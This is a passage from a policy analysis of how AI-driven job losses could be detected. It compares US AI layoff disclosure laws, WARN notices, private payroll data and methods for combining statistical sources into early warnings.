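The survey's biggest weakness is that few businesses reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 answered the additional questions, a response rate of around 10 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the monthly employer survey. With so many replies, chance would move a figure of 2 per cent by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a difference between firms that reply and firms that don't could move it much more. If firms that had cut jobs because of AI were half as likely to reply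 as the rest, a survey figure of 2 per cent would mean a true share of almost 4 per cent.

The 2 per cent figure is less useful for early warning than the working paper's finding that firms were more likely to report a fall in employment if they used AI in more business functions or invested more in changing their operations around it. Once the economists allowed for those two factors, the number of tasks staff used AI for made no significant difference. Among firms that use AI, 57 per cent use it in three functions or fewer. A fall in that percentage could therefore be a better sign of coming job losses than a rise in the share of firms that use AI at all, although the economists found a correlation at one point in time and haven't shown whether wider AI use came before the fall in employment.

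The bureau asks about AI use continuously but has asked the additional questions only in occasional rounds, so there is no regular series on employment effects. Asking them every quarter would help, as would linking the answers to each firm's employment records, which the Congressional Research Service notes is possible. Economists could then check whether firms that reported a fall in employment because of AI had shrunk more than similar firms. They could also look for firms that used no AI and reported no effect from it, but lost staff as their competitors adopted it.

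## What would the new disclosure laws reveal, and when?

Only about one business in ten answered the Census Bureau's additional questions about AI. Legislators in three states and in Congress have written rules that would compel answers. California and Connecticut have added AI to the notice that employers file before a large layoff, as New York's labour department did in 2025. A New York bill and a federal bill would require companies to report regularly, even if they had laid nobody off.

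| | California: SB 951 | Connecticut: Public Act 26-15 | New York: AI Labor Information Act | Federal: AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Employers that lay off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75, or that close or move such a site | Employers that file a federal WARN notice | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones | Publicly traded companies and federal agencies; private companies if regulators add them |
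| AI's role in the job loss | "in whole or in substantial part" | "related to" | "in full or in part" | "substantially due" |
| Content | Number, occupation and place of the jobs; tasks automated; type of technology | Whether technology was involved | Estimates of jobs lost, gained and left unfilled; how the company uses AI | Numbers laid off, hired and retrained; posts left unfilled |
| Deadline | 60 days before the layoff | Usually 60 days before | 1 March, for the previous year | 30 days after each quarter |
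| Publication | Summaries of notices, and a quarterly state total | None required | Within 120 days of 1 March | Within 60 days of the quarter's end |
| Penalty | Up to $500 a day for failing to give notice | None in the section on AI | Up to $500 a day, after 90 days to comply | None |
| Status | Signed 30 September 2026 | In force since 1 October 2026 | Passed by the legislature; governor's decision unconfirmed | Introduced in both chambers |

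California's law amends the state's WARN act (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that it leaves the act's thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged. Giella gives July 2027 as the law's starting date, but the final text contains no starting date, and most new California laws take effect on 1 January.

Connecticut's rule is one short section of *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), a 74-page act on AI. It applies to employers covered by the federal WARN Act, meaning those with at least 100 employees, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

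The fate of New York's bill is less clear. On 27 August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). On 23 November, Hochul finished deciding on a batch of 61 bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21 (Clark, *Full list*, 2026). One of the vetoed bills would have made generative AI systems warn users about inaccuracy. Her decision on the AI Labor Information Act was still unconfirmed in early December. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel, notes in *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* that Hochul has vetoed other substantial AI bills under pressure from business.

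Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the federal bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), in November 2025, and it went to committee, according to its official record. A House version followed in June 2026.

### From 60 days before to 18 months after

If a company replaced 100 people with AI on 1 January 2027, officials would learn of it at very different times under the four rules.

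| Rule | Officials learn | The public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| California | 60 days before | With the state's regular WARN data; the law sets no deadline |
| Connecticut | 60 days before | No duty to publish the answer about AI |
| Federal bill | Up to 119 days after | Up to 149 days after |
| New York bill | Up to 425 days after | Up to 545 days after |

The lag is longest for jobs lost on the first day of a reporting period. Averaged over the whole period, the federal bill's lag would be about 75 days from job loss to report and 105 days from job loss to publication. New York's would be about eight months to the report and a year to publication. Both would be slower than Stanford's payroll study, which took about six weeks.

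A drafting problem could make the federal lag even longer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) would require the Labor Department to summarise the disclosures that companies submit "during the quarter". But companies would submit their January to March figures in April, which is in the next quarter. Read literally, the bill would let the department publish those figures as late as 29 August, 240 days after a job loss on 1 January. Legislators probably meant a maximum of 149 days, and could fix the wording by referring to the quarter that the disclosures cover.

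New York's first reports would be due on 1 March 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. Companies would have to estimate how AI had affected their staff during 2026, when most had no reason to track this.

A WARN notice can arrive before any payroll record changes. With 60 days' notice, officials would know about a layoff 77 days before ADP's weekly estimate could include it, because that estimate has a 17-day lag. New York's WARN law requires 90 days' notice. But some employers send staff home on the day of the notice and keep paying them until the notice period ends, so the work has already stopped by the time payroll changes. Federal law also allows shorter notice when an employer could not have foreseen the cause.

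### Do WARN notices predict job losses?

Economists have tested WARN notices as predictors of job losses in general, though not of losses caused by AI. In *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland used notices going back to 1990. When the number of workers covered by a state's notices rose, new unemployment claims and the unemployment rate tended to rise afterwards and private employment tended to fall. The relationship was strongest one and two months ahead, which fits the 60-day notice period. A national index they built from the notices also substantially improved real-time forecasts of manufacturing employment.

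These forecasts use the number of workers listed on the notices, which is passive data. They would work just as well if every employer left the AI question blank, as all of them did in New York's first year. The answers to that question have no comparable record as a predictor, and building one will take years.

The results for manufacturing may not carry over to office work. A factory often closes all at once, with a notice that covers hundreds of people. An accounting firm can shrink for years by not replacing people who leave, without ever having to file a notice.

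### One layoff, four answers

The rules also differ in how much AI must have contributed to job cuts. For example, a company might dismiss 100 people at one office, 20 because AI has taken over their work and 30 only because sales have fallen. The other 50 would have kept their jobs if only one of these changes had happened.

In Connecticut, the company would answer yes, and a count of the workers on such notices would include all 100. Under New York's bill, it would report 70, because AI was at least part of the cause for that many. Under California's law or the federal bill, it could report from 20 to 70, depending on whether its lawyers considered a shared cause "substantial". The totals from different states therefore can't be added together.

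The rules cover different technologies. California and Connecticut include other kinds of automation as well as AI, so a supermarket that replaced cashiers with self-service tills would count there but not under the New York or federal bills. California does require the employer to name the type of technology, so researchers could separate tills from language models there.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would have companies give one combined estimate of employees who were displaced or whose hours fell. A company that dismissed 50 people would report the same number as one that cut 50 people's week by an hour. The bill also doesn't say whether a business should count only its staff in New York. If a national bank included all its branches, jobs lost in Texas would appear in New York's total.

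### What the rules would miss

| Event, in a state with the rule | California | Connecticut | New York bill | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public company replaces 40 of the 200 people at an office with AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It replaces 200 agency workers | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A private accounting firm with 400 staff hires no trainees | No | No | Perhaps | Only if regulators extend the rule to such firms |
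| A start-up with 45 staff uses AI to do work that once took 100 people | No | No | No | No |

An employer can stay below the WARN thresholds by spreading out its cuts. At a large site in California, it could dismiss 49 people every 30 days, or nearly 600 a year, without filing a notice. The federal law that Connecticut relies on is harder to avoid this way because it generally adds together cuts made within 90 days unless they had separate causes.

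California's legislators considered a much broader law. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that one early version would have required 90 days' notice before technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Employers would also have had to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation, with a penalty of up to $500 a day in later drafts. Legislators removed the hiring notice before passing the bill. The final law instead requires a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028, and that report may recommend such a notice.

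If the Ohio firm had been in California, even the hiring notice might not have applied to it. The final law defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as a permanent end to hiring for a job, and the partners' decision covered only one year's intake.

The federal bill would close part of this gap by counting posts that a company decides not to fill because of AI. But it includes only posts that someone occupied "during the prior quarter". If an accountant left in February and the company waited until September to abandon the post, the company would not have to report the vacancy. A company could also keep a vacancy nominally open and never decide whether to fill it. New York's bill has no such time limit, but it too covers only posts that someone has held before.

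Even if the Ohio firm had a New York office and so had to report, it isn't obvious whether its trainee posts would qualify. Last year's 20 trainees are still there and have moved on to more advanced work. The partners could honestly report 20 posts if they thought the trainees had left them empty, or none if they thought the trainees were still doing the same jobs with more experience.

### Arguments for and against making employers report

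The main argument for mandates is that only employers know their own plans, as the Ohio partners knew theirs in January. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that policymakers lack reliable data on when, where and how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. Hinchey argues that yearly reports would show which industries and regions need retraining.

A law can also give every employer the same definitions. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked legislators for standard definitions so that researchers could "compare apples to apples", according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). But each of the four measures sets its own test instead of using a shared definition.

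A third advantage is that a state can punish false filings, which it can't do with statements to the press. But the penalties are weak. A company that ignored New York's requirement for a year would owe at most $182,500, and the labour commissioner must reduce or waive that if the company complies within 90 days of being warned. The federal bill has no penalty for companies that don't file. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that a company disbelieved its own estimate of AI's effect.

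Opponents of mandates doubt that employers' answers would be useful. GovAI asks whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. If an honest employer can defend any figure from 20 to 70, larger fines might only lead its lawyers to recommend the figure that is easiest to defend.

Employers also object to the work involved. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* opposes what it calls an "intensive, annual report". Businesses would have to report employment figures and also describe why, how often and for how long they use AI, how people oversee it and how they protect personal data. Most of that would reveal little about changes in employment.

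Disclosure laws also cost the government money. California's employment department expected to spend $1.8 million up front and at least $400,000 a year on an April version of SB 951, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). The narrower final law should cost less. The same $400,000 would add about 2,100 employer accounts to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey, based on the bureau's 2015 estimate of about $190 per account.

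Mandates also give employers a reason to relabel what they do. To avoid questions, a company could call a layoff a reorganisation, or move the work to a contractor before automating it. If many companies did so as AI spread, reported job losses could fall while actual losses rose.

### The AI DATA Act

Senators Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young have proposed improving federal surveys instead. The Office of Senator Kelly (2026) argues that the government did not design its statistical systems to measure AI's effects on work. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, the Labor Department would publish openings, hires and departures every month by industry, occupation and place. The Commerce Department's Census Bureau would add questions on AI to its business survey and publish the results every quarter. The two departments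 would then combine these and other data in a yearly report.

This approach avoids some of the problems with mandated disclosure. Firms' answers would stay confidential. The openings survey would count hires and departures whatever their cause, so if firms like the one in Ohio took on fewer trainees, it would record fewer hires in accounting.

The bill would still rely partly on attribution, because the business survey would cover changes in hiring "associated with" AI. Businesses wouldn't have to reply, and if nine in ten continued to ignore the questions, publishing the answers every quarter would only produce unreliable figures more often. The bill authorises "such sums as may be necessary" rather than a fixed budget, and Congress would have to approve the money separately.

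Reporting by occupation would also be difficult. The openings survey doesn't currently break down its results this way, and only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). If one in 25 hires in the sample were in a given occupation, the random error in that occupation's total would be about five times as large, in percentage terms, as the error in the total for all hires. The foundation also warns that longer forms could lead more businesses to stop replying.

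It instead favours adding occupations and hours to the wage records that nearly all employers already file. The federal government can't simply order this because the states run the system, but it could pay for new software or make the fields a federal requirement. A House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends common data standards. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, also told the July hearing that wage records should include occupations and that the government should link firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and pay.

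These proposals can work alongside mandates. Banks also sponsors the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would improve federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The federal Clarity Act would let the Labor Department collect its disclosures through an existing survey, so companies wouldn't have to fill in a separate form.

### Asking for facts instead of causes

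Most objections to mandates concern the question about cause. A law could instead require companies to disclose facts that they already know and that an auditor can check.

| Objection | Change to the law | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Employers can't say what AI caused | Ask for staff, hires and planned hires by occupation, and spending on AI | Economists still have to estimate AI's effect |
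| Employers can relabel layoffs | Count everyone who leaves; check a random sample against payrolls and invoices | Companies can change job titles |
| The form is too much work | Use existing payroll filings; survey a sample of small firms | Someone must match job titles to standard occupations |
| Companies will answer for an audience | Keep each company's figures confidential and publish totals | Workers still need a public notice of their own layoff |
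| Contractors and start-ups escape | Ask about spending on contractors; include young firms in the sample | New firms are hard to find quickly |
| The results arrive too late | Collect plans every quarter | Companies change their plans |

On such a form, the Ohio firm would report 20 planned trainees one January and none the next, while its AI budget rose from $320,000 to $640,000. It would not have to say whether one change had caused the other. One firm's report would not prove a link, but comparing many firms' reports could show whether planned trainee numbers tend to fall as AI budgets rise.

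Take 1,000 accounting firms, half of which double their AI budgets. If those firms planned to hire 2 fewer trainees on average and the others 0.5 fewer, the difference would be 1.5. If the changes varied between firms with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of that difference would be

√(25/500 + 25/500) ≈ 0.32.

The difference would be nearly five standard errors, far too large to be chance. But AI might not be the cause, because firms often adopt it while restructuring for other reasons, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out. Economists could reduce this problem by comparing firms that had grown at the same rate and served similar clients before they bought AI.

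The form should also go to firms that use no AI. If a rival that relied on AI took clients from the Ohio firm, simple staff counts would show that the Ohio firm lost more jobs than the rival gained, and so that the industry's total employment fell.

Only a sample of small firms would have to take part. If 2 per cent of small firms had stopped hiring juniors, a random sample of 5,000 would give an estimate of that share with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, provided nearly all the sampled firms replied. Requiring those firms by law to reply would therefore matter more than requiring every firm to report.

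If the form were due 30 days after each quarter ended, the Ohio firm would report its plans by 30 April, more than four months before payroll data showed that no trainees had started. The absence of a job advertisement would be visible earlier, in February, but it might only mean that the firm had switched to another recruitment method. The form would show that the firm planned to hire nobody.

AI spending would be the hardest item to define. Many companies now get AI as part of an office software subscription, and a firm that pays $500,000 for one may not know how much of that is for AI. The form could ask how much a company spends on separately purchased AI services and which of its software packages include AI. Regulators would need to update these definitions as products changed, and publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a while so that a change in definition wasn't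 mistaken for a sudden rise in AI use.

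## Does combining the sources give an earlier or more reliable warning?

A quarterly form on hiring plans and AI spending would still be one imperfect source among many. Statisticians can combine sources by averaging several estimates of the same number, such as monthly job growth, which makes the estimate more precise. They can also watch separate records for different stages of a change, which makes them less likely to miss it.

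### Averaging by reliability

Suppose a payroll company and a government survey each estimate how many jobs the economy added last month. Each estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 60,000 jobs, and the errors are independent. When one estimate is too high the other is often too low, so averaging cancels some of the error and leaves

60,000 ÷ √2 ≈ 42,000.

Less of it cancels if the two sources tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both miss new firms. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the average has an error of

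60,000 × √((1 + 0.5) ÷ 2) ≈ 52,000.

Adding more sources of the same kind would help only a little. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of any number of sources would still have an error of at least about 42,000, which is the error from averaging just two independent sources.

A more accurate source should get more weight. When errors are independent, the best weight for each source is inversely proportional to the square of its error. If the survey has an error of 60,000 and the payroll company's estimate has an error of 120,000, the survey should get 80 per cent of the weight, which gives a combined error of about 54,000. Weighting them equally would give an error of about 67,000, which is worse than using the survey alone.

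### Merging ADP's payrolls with the official survey

In *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to ADP's records and the official employer survey for 2006 to 2018. They assumed that true job growth changes gradually and that both sources measure it with random error. They then used a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity through noisy measurements, to estimate true growth and the size of each source's error.

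The two sources were about equally reliable. The employer survey's error was between 61,000 and 69,000 jobs a month, depending on the version of the model, and ADP's was similar. The best average of the two for a single month gave ADP 49 per cent of the weight. This is plausible because ADP's records covered about 20 per cent of private employees and the firms that answered the survey employed about 15 per cent. The two sources' errors were not significantly correlated. When the economists replaced ADP's data with the household survey, the household survey got only 4 per cent of the weight, which implies an error about five times as large as the employer survey's.

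Averaging the two sources for a single month would give an error of about 45,000. The filter reduced this to about 34,000 by also using the months before and after. But data from later months don't exist yet when a warning is needed, so the improvement in real time would be smaller.

ADP's data were most useful at the start of the Great Recession. By August 2008 private employers had cut about 1.4 million jobs. Official estimates at the time showed a loss of about 750,000, while ADP's records showed about 1 million. ADP's data were less helpful in calmer times, and overestimated job growth in every year from 2013 to 2017. When Cajner and colleagues added the data to other predictors of the final official figure, including market forecasts, the typical error fell only from 84,000 to 80,000 jobs.

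The best weights can also change. ADP's series explained about 58 per cent of the variation in official job growth before ADP revised it in early 2026, and about 50 per cent afterwards, according to Econbrowser's *Nowcasting January Private NFP* (2026). Anyone still using the old weights would have relied too heavily on ADP.

### "Private Canaries"

In March 2026 five economists presented a broader combination, "Private Canaries", at a monetary policy conference. They added Vanguard's retirement account records and JPMorgan's bank account records to ADP's payroll records. Reuters' *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed* reports that private and official data together gave better forecasts of the monthly payroll figure, its revised value two months later, and job growth six months ahead. ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026) adds that the private data helped predict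 core inflation.

The economists used 2025 as a case study. ADP's data suggested from the spring that the labour market was weakening, while the first official reports for May and June showed strong growth. By September, the estimate for June had been revised from a gain of 147,000 jobs to a loss of 13,000, according to Semiotic's *The jobs report has a second draft*. The economists concluded that the Federal Reserve would probably have cut interest rates sooner if it had used the combined data. Waller cited ADP's figures at the time and voted for a cut in July, but the Fed waited until September.

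Daly (2026), one of two regional Federal Reserve bank presidents who commented on the paper, agreed in *Panel Discussion on the Value of Private-Sector Data* that private data are useful, but "not always". ADP's employment levels and the official ones have a correlation of 0.98, so either series is enough to show the long-run trend. Private data matter more when conditions change suddenly. In late March 2020, the Fed's weekly estimates from ADP's records showed large job losses more than a month before the official report did, according to the IMF's *Alternative Data and Monetary Policy* (2025).

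Daly was less sure that better employment data would have changed the decision in 2025, because officials were also uncertain about tariffs, inflation and growth. She asked the economists to add cases where relying on their forecasts would have led to a mistake. Such cases would be especially useful for early warning, since a successful case study can't show how often the method gives false alarms. Paulson (2026), in *Discussion Points on “Private Canaries”*, agreed that private data can improve policy but called them a complement to official statistics. There have been only 12 recessions since 1950, so long public series are especially valuable for recognising turning points.

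Three of the five authors work for the companies that supplied the data: Fiona Greig at Vanguard, Michael Feroli at JPMorgan and Nela Richardson at ADP, according to Chicago Booth's *2026 US Monetary Policy Forum* (2026). These companies benefit if policymakers value the data, but the other two authors are university professors.

A check by an economist outside these companies was less favourable. The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* found that ADP's estimate matched the direction of the official one in about 90 per cent of months from 2022 to 2025, but came within 25 per cent of its size in fewer than half. For April 2020, ADP estimated a loss of 6.1 million jobs, while the official estimate was 19.6 million. This seems to conflict with the Fed's success that spring, but the difference may be that the Fed had the underlying records, which show who was actually being paid.

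Neither "Private Canaries" nor Cajner and colleagues tested an AI-driven change. Both studied total employment, where such a change could be hard to see. The shortfall in young workers' jobs, about 25,000 a month across the private sector, is smaller than even the filter's error of 34,000.

### Combining hiring and layoffs

The Chicago Fed combines sources in a way that might suit AI better. Its model, described in the Chicago Fed's *Blending Traditional and Alternative Labor Market Data with CHURN* (2025), uses ten series, including jobless claims, Google searches about unemployment, and Indeed's job advertisements relative to ADP's payrolls. From these it estimates the rate at which workers lose jobs, s, and the rate at which unemployed people find them, f. Unemployment then tends towards

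s ÷ (s + f).

If 1 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month and 24 per cent of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 24), or 4 per cent. If the job-finding rate falls to 19 per cent, unemployment rises to 5 per cent with no increase in layoffs.

In a test from January 2018 to April 2025, the model's forecasts of the next unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for economists' consensus forecast and 0.31 for a forecast of no change. The test used revised data that forecasters didn't have at the time, so it may overstate the model's advantage. Other countries use similar methods. In *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data*, Schiavoni, Palm and colleagues (2019) combined the Dutch household survey with benefit claims and Google searches to estimate unemployment before the survey results were ready.

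### Three changes on a calendar

An AI-driven change might first appear in only one record, so there would be no other signal to average it with. Three hypothetical cases show how much the best source depends on what happens.

- On 1 March 2027 an AI developer in California hands most of its research to AI. It dismisses nobody and uses chips it already has.
- On 4 January 2027, 1,000 accounting firms like the one in Ohio start giving trainees' work to AI. None of them advertises for trainees on 1 February, so 20,000 people don't start work on 1 September.
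- On 1 October 2027 a publicly traded insurer dismisses the 300 staff of a claims department in California because AI does their work. It began using the AI, and stopped advertising for the department, on 1 July.

The table gives the earliest date on which each source would include the change, assuming organisations keep publishing as quickly as they have so far and the proposed laws take effect.

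| Source | Developer | Accounting firms | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' internal logs | 1 March | 4 January | 1 July |
| Figures AI companies choose to publish | 22 March | 26 February | No fixed date |
| California's confidential summary of internal AI use | 31 March | Never | Never |
| Job advertisements | Never | 6 February | 6 July |
| WARN notice | Never | Never | 2 August |
| Challenger's count of announced job cuts | Never | Never | Early September |
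| Jobless claims | Never | Never | 14 October |
| ADP's weekly estimate | Never | 21 September | 26 October |
| Vanguard's hiring data; household and employer surveys | Never | Early October | Early November |
| Official survey of openings, hires and departures | Never | Early November | Early December |
| ADP's records by age and occupation | Never | Mid-November | Mid-December |
| Tax count and linked wage records | Never | January to March 2028 | April to June 2028 |
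| Federal disclosure bill | Never | Never | 30 January 2028 |
| New York's yearly report, for companies it covers | Perhaps 1 March 2028 | Perhaps 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| Chip sales, satellite images and electricity use | Never | Never | Never |

The Census Bureau's business survey could cover the accounting firms and the insurer, but it includes questions about AI's effect on employment too irregularly for us to say when it would provide a warning.

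Someone could still overlook a change that had entered the data. The 20,000 missing trainees would be less than a sixth of the employer survey's monthly margin of error. The insurer's 300 staff would not stand out among roughly 200,000 new jobless claims that week, but the WARN notice would name their employer.

In the developer's case, every source with a date depends on what the developer decides to record or report. Even the confidential summary would include the change only if the developer had assessed it as a catastrophic risk. Combining all the public labour-market data would therefore give no warning. Outside testers might notice faster progress later, once the developer released a better model.

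In the accounting firms' case, waiting for confirmation would make the warning more reliable but delay it by more than nine months. Job advertisements would change in early February, but payroll data on young accountants would not be available until mid-November. For the insurer, the clearest source is the WARN notice, which would arrive 73 days before the jobless claims.

AI companies' internal logs change first in all three cases, but outsiders can't normally see them. Among the other sources, the figures AI companies choose to publish change first for the developer, and job advertisements change first for the accounting firms and the insurer. A government would therefore have to watch several sources. But if it watched five independent sources, each with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year without AI-driven change, at least one would give a false alarm in 41 per cent of such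 years.

### Sources that give the same false alarm

Requiring two sources to agree reduces this problem. Suppose three independent sources each have a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If the government acts only when at least two signal a change, the hit rate rises to 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate falls to 2.8 per cent. If the initial probability of a real change is 5 per cent, such an alarm raises it to 63 per cent, compared with 30 per cent after an alarm from one source.

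A recession would undermine this, because it can reduce job advertisements, junior hiring and payrolls at the same time. Suppose 15 per cent of years without AI-driven change are recession years, and each source gives a false alarm in half of those years and in 3 per cent of the others. Each source's overall false-alarm rate is still about 10 per cent, but at least two of the three now give false alarms in the same year in 7.7 per cent of years without AI-driven change, nearly three times as often as before. The same alarm would then raise the probability of a real change only to 38 per cent, even if the sources still detected real changes independently.

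A fall in immigration can have a similar effect. Employ America quotes Cook as saying in February 2026 that low payroll growth did not necessarily mean a weaker labour market, because immigration policy had probably reduced the supply of workers. ADP, Vanguard and the official surveys could all record fewer hires because of that smaller supply. Vanguard (2026) notes that low hiring can be an early sign of layoffs, but that this time it came with slow growth in the labour force and little change in unemployment.

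Sources can also share a method. ADP and the Bureau of Labor Statistics both adjust their estimates to the same tax count, so an error in that count would affect both. Studies of payrolls, wage records and job advertisements all rely on estimates of AI exposure. If those estimates mostly identify office jobs that are vulnerable for other reasons, the studies will agree with each other and still be wrong about AI.

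An analyst could look for falls in exposed occupations that don't occur elsewhere, but a recession that hits office work hardest could produce the same pattern. Ignoring every alarm during a recession would also be risky, because firms may automate most then. More evidence about individual firms would help.

### Checking one record against another

Suppose the insurer tells regulators that it closed its claims department because business was slow. Its payroll shows 300 fewer claims handlers, and its AI bill has risen from $1 million to $6 million a year. If it still processes 500,000 claims a year, slow business is a poor explanation. Another company might tell investors that AI replaced 300 people. If its AI bill is unchanged and its payments to a contractor abroad have risen by $12 million, it probably moved the work to the contractor.

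| Amount of work | AI spending | Payments to contractors | Likely reason for a smaller payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Higher | Steady | AI replaced staff |
| Steady | Steady | Higher | Contractors took over the work |
| Lower | Steady | Steady | The company lost business |
| Lower | Higher | Steady | Unclear: AI, lost business or both |

These comparisons can mislead. The contractor may use AI itself, and software subscriptions can hide some of a company's AI spending. A company in the third row may also have lost its business to a rival that uses AI. The comparisons are therefore better for choosing which companies to audit than for proving what happened.

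A similar check could test what a developer reports about its research. Suppose satellite images suggest that the developer has the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips, and its records show that customers use 400,000 of them. At most 600,000 are left for training and research. If the developer reports using only 100,000 for those purposes, an auditor should ask about the other 500,000. But if the satellite estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the true remainder could be between about 310,000 and 1 million. The check would catch only large discrepancies, and only if the auditor knew which chips the developer rented to or from others.

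### What linking the records would require

To check thousands of companies this way, an agency would have to link their payrolls, AI spending and disclosures. It could match the records by employer tax number, then replace the number with a code before economists saw the data. The economists would work on secure government computers, and officials would check their results before release so that no table revealed any one company's figures.

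Companies currently rarely allow researchers to match a firm's records across sources. Greig (2023), in *The Importance of Private Sector Data to Federal Statistics*, lists the lack of individual records and companies' opaque methods of producing data among the drawbacks of private sources. For example, ADP withholds employers' names, so economists can't match a firm's payroll with its AI spending.

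Cajner and colleagues propose linking some of ADP's records to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' databases on secure government computers. Economists could then compare ADP's clients with similar firms and see whether firms change when they join ADP. They could also find errors in the official data, such as a firm listed under the wrong industry.

Getting the data regularly would raise further problems. In an earlier version of the paper, Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2019) thought the bureau would probably need employers' consent to collect their data from a payroll processor. If the bureau paid for the data and then stopped its own survey, the processor could raise the price, because few other companies could replace it. The bureau would be safer keeping its survey even if the private data were better.

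A law that gave an agency access to companies' records of AI spending would also have to say what the agency could use them for. Companies would have less reason to resist if the agency could use the records only for statistics. Federal law already restricts statistical agencies from using confidential answers for enforcement. Under the same restriction, economists could estimate how many companies had misreported AI's role in layoffs, but they couldn't give the labour department their names. To penalise a particular company, the department would need its own legal power to inspect payrolls and invoices.
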